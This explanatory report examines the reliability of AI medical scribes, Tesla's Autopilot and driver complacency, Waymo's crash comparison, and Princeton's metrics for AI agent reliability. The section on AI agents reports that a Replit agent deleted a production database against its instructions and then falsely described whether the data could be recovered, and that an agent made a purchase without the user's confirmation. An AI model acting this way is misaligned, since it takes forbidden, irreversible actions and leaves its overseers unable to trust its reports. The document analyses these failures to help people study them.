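*Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) tested seven commercial scribes on the same eight consultations, performed by actors. All seven made errors. Four doctors rated each error from 1 to 5, and a rating of 4 or higher meant it could delay a diagnosis, affect treatment or be fatal.

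| Type of error | Share of all errors | Share rated 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 83.8% | 5.3% |
| Factual inaccuracy | 8.3% | 17.6% |
| Hallucination | 7.8% | 18.8% |

An invented or inaccurate statement was more than three times as likely to be serious as an omission. One scribe recorded a non-smoker as a pipe smoker, and four suggested a diagnosis that the clinician had never mentioned. But omissions were common enough to make up 60% of the serious errors, so a hospital that measured only hallucinations would miss most of them.

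Scribes can also put true information in the wrong place. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found that two of three commercial products had written up telephone consultations as if they included a physical examination. In one call, the clinician said that an examination was impossible, but the note had an examination section describing the patient's rash. A later reader would think the clinician had seen the rash, when the patient had only described it.

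### One note in three, by one standard

Fox and colleagues ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through the three products, mostly in August 2026, and found at least one confirmed error in 31% of the 565 notes. To identify the errors, one AI model proposed possible ones and two then tried to refute them, with a third to settle disagreements. Two doctors who checked samples agreed with 32 of the 33 confirmed errors they saw, though one was an author of the study.

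The products had no access to patient records. In a hospital, such access might have prevented some invented names and dates. Excluding those errors lowers the figure to 25%. However, one of the doctors also reviewed nine errors that the AI models had rejected and considered all nine genuine.

The result depends heavily on how strict the reviewers are. They confirmed 9% of a sample of the proposed errors when Fox and colleagues told them to reject any they could reasonably explain away, and 79% of the same sample under a more lenient instruction. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error, depending on the standard.

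Error rates also depend on whether they are counted per sentence or per note. In a study by Asgari and colleagues, which had ties to a vendor, doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of nearly 13,000 sentences in AI-written notes. At that rate, if errors are independent, a 25-sentence note would have a 31% chance of containing at least one.

Doctors' own notes are imperfect too. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study that found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same visits. In a larger comparison they also cite, raters who did not know who had written each note scored notes from 11 AI scribes below human notes on every aspect of quality.

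### The Pieces Technologies settlement

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises hospital patients' conditions and treatment for staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement over this and similar claims. At least four major Texas hospitals were using the software, and Pieces said it had generated more than 5.4 million summaries.

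The attorney general's press release states that Pieces made deceptive claims, but it describes the investigation's outcome more cautiously, saying the figures were "likely inaccurate" and "may have deceived" hospitals about the product's safety. The settlement did not establish the true rate.

Pieces paid no penalty, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The company agreed to disclose more clearly how it describes its products' performance, and to tell customers how to use the products and what harm they could cause. It also agreed to make sure hospital staff know how much to rely on them.

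The company denied any wrongdoing. It told Becker's Hospital Review (*Company resolves AI ad dispute with Texas AG*) that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately and that the press release "dangerously misrepresents" the agreement. It also said that the industry lacked a system for classifying hallucinations by risk and that the company was developing one.

Pieces was right that no common standard existed, but this also made its figure hard for hospitals to interpret. The rate could refer to summaries, sentences or individual facts, and it depends on what counts as severe. It was also very low. Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences, or 1,470 per 100,000. If only one in a hundred of those were severe, the rate would be about 15 per 100,000. They studied different software, so this does not prove Pieces wrong, but the company would have needed to check hundreds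 of thousands of outputs to support its claim.

### What clinicians gain

AI scribes seem to make doctors' work less exhausting. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to use Microsoft's DAX, Nabla or no scribe. Burnout scores improved by about 7% with either scribe compared with the control group, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* describes a randomised trial with 66 clinicians that also found lower burnout scores.

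Some of the larger effects come from weaker studies. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. The study had no control group, so part of the improvement may have had other causes.

The time savings are small. EMARKETER's *AI scribes raise ROI questions after minimal time saved in study* reports that in the UCLA trial, Nabla saved 23 seconds per note compared with the control group, while DAX's 5-second saving was not statistically significant. A study of 8,581 clinicians, cited in *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, linked adopting a scribe to about 16 fewer minutes of documentation per eight scheduled hours. The main benefit may be that doctors no longer have to take notes while listening to a patient.

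Doctors in the UCLA trial said the notes "occasionally" contained clinically significant inaccuracies, most often omissions or wrong pronouns. The trial recorded one mild patient safety event. These reports cover only the errors doctors noticed, so they probably undercount omissions.

### Checking a note after the recording is gone

Vendors and hospitals rely on the doctor who signs the note to catch its mistakes. This works best for false statements, which the doctor can see on the page. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) points out that to notice an omission, the doctor has to reconstruct the visit from memory. That is part of the work the scribe was supposed to remove, and it gets harder after a day of back-to-back appointments.

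A second AI system is not yet a good substitute. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion to the census by Fox and colleagues, found that AI checkers could verify what a note contained but were little better than chance at detecting omissions.

A reviewer needs the recording to fully check a medical note. If the vendor deletes the audio but keeps the transcript, the reviewer can compare the note with the transcript but can't check the transcript against what people said. An invented sentence about antibiotics would look like the patient's own words, and a note that repeated it would pass the check. If the vendor deletes the transcript too, nobody can tell whether the software dropped a symptom or the patient never mentioned it. The studies of Whisper and of scribes found errors only because the researchers had the audio or a reliable transcript.

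There are good reasons to delete recordings. They contain some of people's most private conversations, which a data breach could expose. Doctors would also rarely replay them, since the consultations in the test by Draper and colleagues averaged about seven minutes, far longer than the 23 seconds Nabla saved. But a hospital could keep recordings for a limited period, or keep a sample with patients' consent, and use them for audits and complaints. The period would have to be long enough for patients to read their notes and object.

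## Driver assistance and the attention of drivers

A driver who supervises a car's software may have only a second or two to notice a mistake and act, whereas a doctor can correct an AI-written note after the patient has left. People buy driver assistance to make driving easier, but they also take on the new job of watching a system that rarely requires them to intervene.

### Who has to watch the road

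SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (the car drives itself everywhere). A Level 2 system can steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver has to keep watching the road, according to *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. At Level 3, the car watches the road itself, but the driver must be ready to take over. At Level 4, the car needs no driver, but only in certain places or conditions.

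Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised) are Level 2 systems, while Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4. The levels describe who is responsible for noticing a problem, not how well the software drives. Even if a Level 2 car went a month without a mistake, its driver would still have to be ready for one.

Tesla now has both cars that need an attentive driver and cars that do not. *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of car safety, reports that Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, in September 2026 with a few Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals.

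### What Tesla's names suggested and its manual said

Tesla's advertising and its manual described the driver's role very differently. A Tesla video said of the driver, "He is not doing anything. The car is driving itself." Tesla had staged parts of the video, and one of its cars crashed during filming. The manual for the 2019 Model S restricted Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, to highways and limited-access roads "with a fully attentive driver". Both quotations appear in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a ruling before the trial over a fatal crash.

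Drivers could switch on Autopilot on two-lane county roads, despite the manual's instruction not to use Autosteer there.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, mostly made predictions about what the company's cars would be able to do. In 2017 he said that owners would be able to sleep in their moving cars in about two years. In April 2019 he said that within a year or so, human intervention would probably make the car less safe, though he also expected Tesla to keep checking for hands on the wheel for at least six months. A careful listener could tell these predictions from descriptions of the current product, but Tesla was selling that product under a name that better fit what he predicted.

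NHTSA concluded that the word "Autopilot" was misleading because it suggests that the driver is not in control. It noted that other carmakers generally used words such as "assist" for similar technology.

### How drivers understood the systems

*What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a telephone survey that asked each of 2,005 US drivers about two of five Level 2 systems, chosen at random. The interviewers gave only the systems' names, without brands or descriptions, to test the names separately from the cars. The IIHS reports that 48% of people asked about "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for every other name. Six per cent thought a nap would be all right, compared with 3% for the other names.

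One of the other names was Cadillac's Super Cruise, the only one of the five systems that did not warn drivers when they took their hands off the wheel. People were therefore more likely to think they could let go of the wheel with a system that prohibited it than with Super Cruise, which allowed it.

Tesla told Digital Trends that the survey did not represent Tesla owners or people with experience of Autopilot. This is correct, and it matters because owners can learn things from the car that the name "Autopilot" does not convey. But a later survey of owners, the IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), was not much more reassuring. It covered about 600 people who regularly used one of three systems.

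| System | Hands off the wheel for long periods | Locks out inattentive drivers | Owners comfortable treating the car as self-driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadillac Super Cruise | Allowed | Yes | 53% |
| Tesla Autopilot | Not allowed | Yes | 42% |
| Nissan/Infiniti ProPILOT Assist | Not allowed | No | 12% |

The name cannot be the whole explanation, since Super Cruise had the highest figure. Cadillac's commercials showed drivers clapping along to a song, and people may learn to relax when a system lets them drive with their hands in their laps, whatever it is called. The systems' owners also differed in age and sex. With about 200 owners of each system, the gap between Cadillac and Tesla is only slightly larger than chance would readily produce, but both figures are far above Nissan's.

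People can also know that a car does not drive itself and still act as if it did. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, only 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. The IIHS instead asked owners what they were comfortable doing, which is probably closer to how they behave on a long, dull journey.

### Why better software can make a worse supervisor

Drivers can come to rely too much on a system even when they know its limits, because each uneventful mile gives them a reason to expect another. As the software makes fewer mistakes, drivers may become less ready for them, which could cancel out the improvement.

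Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and drivers correct 99% of these mistakes. In a million miles, the system makes 1,000 mistakes and 10 go uncorrected. An update then cuts the number of mistakes to 100, but drivers pay less attention and correct only 85% of them, so 15 go uncorrected and driving becomes more dangerous. Drivers would have to correct at least 90% of the mistakes for the update to do no harm.

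The problem disappears if the software becomes good enough. If it made one mistake in a million miles, even a sleeping driver would be safer than the attentive one in the first case. The most dangerous systems are in between, good enough that drivers trust them but still in need of a driver.

Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how hard it is to watch for rare events. Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a clock face in regular steps and occasionally made a double jump. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people do other tasks in a flight simulator while software monitored the engines. People caught about a third of the software's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing.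 People who only had to monitor the software did well, which suggests that trust does the most harm when something else, such as a phone, competes for attention.

Doctors given faulty AI advice make similar mistakes, even without first seeing a long run of correct answers. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggested rating was right and 46% when it was wrong. The accuracy of the least experienced fell from 80% to 20%.

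In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). The researchers randomly assigned the doctors to see either correct advice from ChatGPT on six written cases or advice with deliberate errors in three of them. The doctors did not have to use the advice. They scored 85% on average with correct advice and 73% with the partly wrong version.

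This average understates the effect, because half of the second group's cases had correct advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered the second group's performance by about 23 percentage points on the other three cases. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial does not show whether the second group would have done better without any. It also does not show whether the training helped, because all the doctors had received it, but the training clearly did not fully protect them from the AI's errors.

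### Training, reminders and lockouts

Training can teach drivers what a display means but still not prepare them for everything it leaves out. In another IIHS experiment, 80 volunteers watched videos filmed from the driver's seat of a Mercedes with Level 2 assistance. Half had first received a short explanation of the dashboard icons. The training helped people notice when the car had stopped steering itself, but many still could not explain why. Most people in both groups struggled to understand what was happening when a vehicle ahead was still out of the system's range.

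Most owners in the 2022 survey who had received reminders to pay attention found them helpful, although some also found them annoying. But about 40% of the Cadillac and Tesla owners said their system had at some point switched off and would not restart. Some had confused a brief pause with a lockout. The rest had presumably ignored several warnings first, so reminders alone had not been enough for them.

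Designers can also give drivers something to do, as in cars that let the driver make small steering corrections without switching the assistance off. Drivers of those cars were 40% to 48% less likely than others to say that they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that would make most people nervous, according to the IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*. These are survey answers rather than observed behaviour, but the idea fits the laboratory findings. Employers whose staff review AI output can also plant known errors and see who catches them.

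### The crash on Card Sound Road

George McGee bought a Tesla Model S in early 2019, partly to help with a 100-mile drive between Boca Raton and Key Largo in Florida. On 25 April he was using Autopilot on Card Sound Road, a rural two-lane road with almost no lighting. He pressed the accelerator, raising the speed from the system's limit of 45 mph to 62 mph. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it.

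The car went past a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it neither sounded an alarm nor braked. About 66 seconds before the crash, it had displayed a message that its cruise control would not brake while the driver was pressing the accelerator. Autopilot showed a visual alert and switched itself off 1.65 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 150 feet away.

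McGee testified that he knew Autopilot did not make the car self-driving and that stopping at signs was his job, but that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. A general reminder to stay alert would not have corrected this specific false belief. There was no evidence that he had seen Tesla's video, and he did not think Musk's statements had influenced his purchase.

Tesla had evidence of the driver's inattention. In three months he had received 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot locked him out for ignoring warnings. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and resumed using Autopilot. He had already received one strikeout on the final drive. The car recorded all this, but Tesla did not significantly restrict his use of the feature.

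In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* breaks down the award into $19.5 million for Benavides's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

The verdict concerned whether the car's design was defective and its warnings inadequate, not the name "Autopilot". Judge Beth Bloom had already dismissed the claim that Tesla negligently misrepresented the car. Stempel (2025) reports that the claim about warnings survived partly because the risks might be hard to find in a manual on a touchscreen. An expert for the plaintiffs conceded that she had no empirical data showing that the name confused users.

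Tesla (2025) argued in its motion for a new trial that McGee alone had caused the crash. He was speeding in the dark with his foot on the accelerator, and the company said tests showed that none of the most advanced cars of 2019 could have avoided a crash at that speed. It also said the plaintiffs' lawyers had prejudiced the jury with Musk's predictions and with accidents unlike this one.

Much of this is persuasive. McGee could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at 62 mph, and drivers without Autopilot have run the same stop sign. But whether any car could have stopped in time is a separate question from whether Autopilot should still have been available to him on that road after 23 strikeouts. Tesla replied that restricting Autopilot by location and watching drivers with a camera were not standard in the industry, and that the plaintiffs could only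 speculate that these changes would have prevented the crash.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed, and in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), a page from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that also supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending.

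Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the first jury to consider a fatal Autopilot crash cleared Tesla in a case where the driver had been drinking. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that federal investigators found the driver in a fatal Texas crash had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot. McGee had pressed his accelerator by no more than 20%, which left at least part of the system running.

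### The recall and what followed

In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million US cars, nearly every one it had built with Autopilot. NHTSA had opened an investigation in 2021 and found that Autopilot's warnings did not keep drivers attentive enough. The agency described a mismatch between strong automated control that encouraged drivers to trust the car and weak checks on whether they were watching the road. AgriNews (2023) reports that Tesla disagreed with the agency's conclusion but agreed to update the software.

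The update made alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers used Autosteer away from motorways, and suspended drivers who were repeatedly inattentive. One of the plaintiffs' experts in the Benavides case thought such a suspension would "probably" have kept McGee from using Autopilot that day. Tesla still did not restrict Autopilot to the roads it was designed for.

In April 2024 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether Tesla's Autopilot recall was an adequate remedy. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports at least 20 crashes in cars that had received the recall update. When the agency covered the camera that watches the driver, it could find no difference in when the old and new software began to issue warnings.

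The test result is stronger evidence than the crash count, which is reported without the number of miles driven on Autopilot. By January 2026, Tesla had updated 98.8% of the recalled cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure shows how many cars received the update, but not whether it had any effect on drivers.

### Regulators and the names

California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of using the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" to advertise abilities that its cars did not have. In December 2025, after an administrative law judge found the marketing misleading, the department gave Tesla time to change it or face a 30-day suspension of its licence to sell cars in the state. Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and avoided the suspension in February 2026. It had already added "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving".

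In October 2026, Germany's transport ministry called the name "Full Self-Driving Supervised" misleading, because the driver remains fully responsible. Tesla now sells the system in Europe as "Tesla Assisted Driving", and Germany is backing its approval across the European Union. But Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, found that the new German web page was largely a translation of the American one, and that Tesla still promised there that the car would drive "almost anywhere" under supervision. In the United States, Tesla still uses the old name and charges $99 a month for the system.

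Buyers have found it harder to challenge Tesla's claims as a group. In October 2026 a US appeals court broke up a class action over claims that Tesla's cars could fully drive themselves. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*, there was no proof that every member had seen the same allegedly false statement on Tesla's website. The ruling did not decide whether the statement was true, and the drivers have asked the full court to reconsider.

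### What Tesla's crash figures can show

Tesla argues that a safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers and still protect many more people. The argument is fair, and crash rates could support it. Tesla says on its website that its system is "7x safer" than human drivers. According to the footnote that Lambert cites, the comparison is with an estimated US average.

The average crash rate for all US driving is a poor baseline for a driver-assistance system that people use mostly on safer roads. Suppose that human drivers crash 0.25 times per million miles on motorways and once per million miles elsewhere, and that 30% of all driving is on motorways. The average is then 0.775 crashes per million miles. If 90% of the miles driven with the system are on motorways and the system has no effect on crashes, people using it will crash 0.325 times per million miles. The system would then look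 about 2.4 times safer than the average driver.

Road type probably explains less of the claimed sevenfold difference, since Full Self-Driving also works on city streets. But Teslas are newer than the average American car, and their owners may drive differently. A better comparison would match the cars, drivers and roads, and count the same kinds of crash in both groups.

Even a perfect comparison would measure the software and the driver together. Each time a driver prevents a crash by grabbing the wheel, the trip counts as safe. A low crash rate could therefore show that supervised driving is safe, but not that the car could drive safely without supervision.

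### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo's figures come closer to measuring the software, because nobody sits at the wheel. Waymo researchers Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. Their paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries or deaths.

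Waymo wrote the study, but a scientific journal reviewed it, and other researchers can recount the crashes because Waymo has to report them to NHTSA. Waymo also worked with the insurer Swiss Re on a study of 25.3 million miles, which found 92% fewer injury claims than for human-driven cars. Insurance claims are useful evidence because people outside the company file them.

The human baseline requires some judgement because police never hear about many minor injuries. The researchers assumed that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and raised the human rate to account for them. Without that adjustment, the reduction for pedestrians would be about 88% instead of 92%, so the main result does not depend on it.

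The comparison covers surface streets in mostly warm, dry cities, so it provides little evidence about motorways or snow. It is also too small to compare death rates reliably. About 1.26 people die on American roads per 100 million miles driven, so average human driving would lead to fewer than one death in the 56.7 million miles studied. Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a crash. In December 2025, for example, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses.

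## AI agents that act for their users

AI agents increasingly carry out the steps of a computer task on their own, and their users may see only the result. In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database, the live data a business runs on, although it had been instructed not to. Replit's chief executive apologised. The Working Prototype's blog post *Build for reliability* reports that the agent also gave false information about whether the data was recoverable.

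Five months earlier, OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, had bought a dozen eggs for the Washington Post journalist Geoffrey Fowler, for a total of $31.43, without asking him to confirm the purchase. In March 2024 the news site The Markup reported that New York City's chatbot for businesses was giving illegal advice. The chatbot also gave different answers to the same question. It could not act by itself, so it could cause harm only if business owners believed it.

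Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) begin *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* with these three cases. They write that each system had been judged capable in internal assessments, and they blame the practice of judging agents by their average success rate. Much of what went wrong would not have shown up in that rate. For example, a test that checked only whether the eggs arrived would have counted Fowler's order as a success.

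The organisation that deploys such a system may have to pay for its mistakes. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer travelling to a family funeral that he could claim a discount within 90 days of buying his ticket, even after the trip. The airline's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused the refund. Before a tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and that the customer should have checked its answer elsewhere. The tribunal rejected both arguments and ordered the airline to pay damages.

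### Two agents that are right 90% of the time

Suppose an airline tests two agents on refund requests, which come in ten equally common kinds. Agent A has a 90% chance of handling a request of any kind correctly. Agent B always handles nine of the kinds correctly and always fails on the tenth. Both agents are 90% accurate.

The airline now gives each agent the same request five times. Agent A gets all five right only 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). Agent B gets all five right for nine kinds of request and all five wrong for the tenth. Once the airline knows which kind that is, it can send those requests to its staff and leave the rest to Agent B. It cannot do this with Agent A, which might fail on any request.

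Agent B also has disadvantages. Every customer with the tenth kind of request gets the wrong result until somebody finds the pattern. Majority voting can also reduce random errors, but not systematic ones. If the airline ran Agent A three times on each request and took the majority decision, it would be right 97% of the time, provided the errors were independent. Voting wouldn't correct Agent B's errors, because it would make the same wrong decision in every run. But voting only helps before the agent acts, and an agent may change several records before there is a final answer to vote on.

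### Four parts of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues, all at Princeton University, borrowed their approach from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. Engineers in those fields do not treat good average performance as proof of reliability. The researchers divided reliability into four parts and chose 12 metrics to measure them.

| Part | What it covers | How the researchers measured it |
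|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same result, by a similar route and at a similar cost | They ran each task five times under the same conditions |
| Robustness | Whether the agent still succeeds after a change that should not matter | They reworded instructions, simulated faults in tools and changed data formats |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence shows when it is likely to be wrong | They asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task |
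| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the consequences could be | An AI model read the record of each task and graded any violations |

The overall reliability score runs from 0 to 1 and is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

The agents were tested on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to search the web, run code or read files, and its answer must exactly match the correct one. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up bookings and changes them under the airline's rules. It succeeds only if the database ends up in the correct state.

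The airline part of τ-bench had 50 tasks, but 24 contained errors, so the researchers used the other 26. Some answer keys had the wrong passenger details, and others required the agent to cancel flights in violation of the airline's policy, according to Princeton University's *Benchmark*. An agent that followed the policy would have failed those cancellation tasks.

The first version of the study, in February 2026, covered 14 models, and the final version covers 15. They come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between March 2024 and May 2026. Where possible, the researchers set the "temperature", which controls how random each word choice is, to zero. Results still varied between runs, because small differences in how servers do the calculations can change a model's output. Products that run at a higher temperature may be less consistent than the study suggests.

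### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

The newer models were much more accurate than the older ones but only slightly more reliable. The figures below come from three pages of Princeton University's project. *Provider* covers Google's models, while *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* cover OpenAI's.

| Benchmark | Older and newer model | Accuracy | Reliability score |
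|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.5% to 76.2% | 0.78 to 0.82 |
| τ-bench | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.8% to 82.1% | 0.81 to 0.86 |
| τ-bench | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 | 60.3% to 79.5% | 0.81 to 0.89 |

Success rates and reliability scores are not directly comparable, because even very poor agents get a fairly high reliability score. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages results from two benchmarks, the lowest of the 15 agents succeeded on 16.7% of tasks but scored 0.69 for reliability. The highest reliability score was 0.87, so all 15 agents fall within a range of 0.18.

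It is fairer to compare how much of its predecessor's shortfall each new model removed. On GAIA, Gemini 3.1 Pro halved its predecessor's failure rate but closed less than a fifth of the gap to perfect reliability. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 cut the failure rate by almost half and the reliability gap by about 40%. Reliability therefore lagged far behind accuracy on GAIA's open-ended questions, but much less so on τ-bench's structured customer service tasks. The researchers also found this difference and suggest that τ-bench's narrower choice of actions may make consistent behaviour easier.

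The reliability score is also less independent of accuracy than the researchers intended. Its predictability component is 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. An agent that is always 100% confident has a squared difference of 0 when it succeeds and 1 when it fails, so its predictability equals its accuracy. Many agents' actual predictability scores are close to their accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had an accuracy of 59% on τ-bench and a predictability of 0.60.

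Almost two-thirds of GPT-5.5's reliability gain over GPT-5.2 came from predictability. Consistency on customer-service tasks rose only from 0.80 to 0.84. On GAIA, which includes research tasks, GPT-5.5's consistency was 0.61, according to Princeton University's *Agent*. A business therefore could not infer from the customer-service result how consistently the model would do research.

Agents usually chose the same kinds of action each time but varied the order. This variation matters to a company that has to audit what its agent did, even when the result is correct. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a problem.

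The most accurate model is not always the most reliable. The most reliable agent on the tracker ranked fourth for accuracy. Claude Opus 4.7 tied for first on a broad index of capabilities in April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.7* (2026), but Princeton's researchers found it no more reliable on GAIA than its predecessor.

### Reworded requests, broken tools and broken rules

An agent's accuracy should not depend on how a request is worded. To test this, the researchers had an AI model rewrite each task the way a hurried person might type it. One formal question became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)". On GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept only 69% of its normal accuracy on the rewritten tasks, while the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash kept 88%. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 lost no accuracy.

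Most agents coped almost perfectly with faults in their tools, such as a server that did not respond, but this test was probably too easy. The researchers simulated a fault in 20% of tool calls. In their outline of the code, the test software then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success, so an agent would see an error in only about 2% of calls. Real outages can last much longer than three quick attempts.

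Newer models broke far fewer rules. Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, broke at least one rule in 64% of τ-bench tasks, compared with 6% for GPT-5.5. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. GPT-5.5's violations had an average severity of 0.6, on a scale where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high, so they were not all trivial. But this average is based on only a handful of cases, because there were only 26 tasks.

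### Confidence that does not identify the errors

Newer models are generally better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence is closer to how often they succeed. But they are not always better at identifying which of their own answers are wrong. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated. Its user can expect about one task in five to fail, but can't use the reported confidence to decide which tasks to check.

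The researchers used the AUC, as in the studies of sepsis alerts, to measure how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. An AUC of 0.5 is again no better than chance. On GAIA, the calibration score rose from 0.63 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.79 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but the AUC fell from 0.77 to 0.57. On τ-bench, the AUC rose from 0.57 for GPT-5.2 to 0.72 for GPT-5.5.

A company that sent Gemini 3.5 Flash's least confident answers to a human reviewer would catch only a few more errors than if it picked answers at random. The same policy would work better with GPT-5.5 in customer service, although many errors would still get through.

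These figures depend on how confident the agents said they were. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for open reviews of research, objected that the wording of a question can change a model's stated confidence. Rabanser and colleagues anticipated this kind of objection, arguing that more sophisticated methods need access to a model's internal data, labelled training examples or another AI system, while any customer can ask an agent how sure it is.

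### The faulty consistency formula

The February version of the study had a mistake in its formula for outcome consistency, which measures whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail. With five runs, every task with mixed results scored 0, whether the agent had succeeded once or four times. Four readers independently noticed the mistake, and the researchers corrected the formula in the final version.

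The original formula divided the variance of the results by the largest variance possible at that success rate, then subtracted the answer from 1. If p is the share of successful runs, the largest possible variance is p(1 − p). The researchers used the sample variance, which estimates the variance of a larger population from a small sample and equals 1.25 × p(1 − p) for five runs. Every mix of successes and failures therefore scored 1 − 1.25, or −0.25, and the software turned negative scores into 0.

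The corrected formula is (2p − 1)².

| Successful runs out of five | February 2026 score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

Princeton attributes the mistake to the choice of variance, but this explanation is incomplete. With the ordinary variance, the original division would have given exactly 1, and every mixed task would still have scored 0. The new formula works because it also divides by 0.25, the largest variance possible at any success rate.

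The old scores are still useful if readers interpret them correctly. A task scored 1 when all five runs agreed and 0 otherwise, so the average was the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. *New Paper*, a blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about the February version, gave a range of 30% to 75%. Agents therefore produced mixed results on 25% to 70% of tasks, which is easier to grasp than the corrected score.

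The new formula also makes agents look somewhat steadier than they are. An agent that succeeded half the time, at random, should score 0. Over five runs, though, it would score 0.2 on average, because chance sometimes makes all five runs, or four of them, turn out the same way. The researchers say they wanted to describe the runs they observed, not to estimate future ones. A business deciding whether to use an agent cares about future runs, and would need more than five test runs to predict them well.

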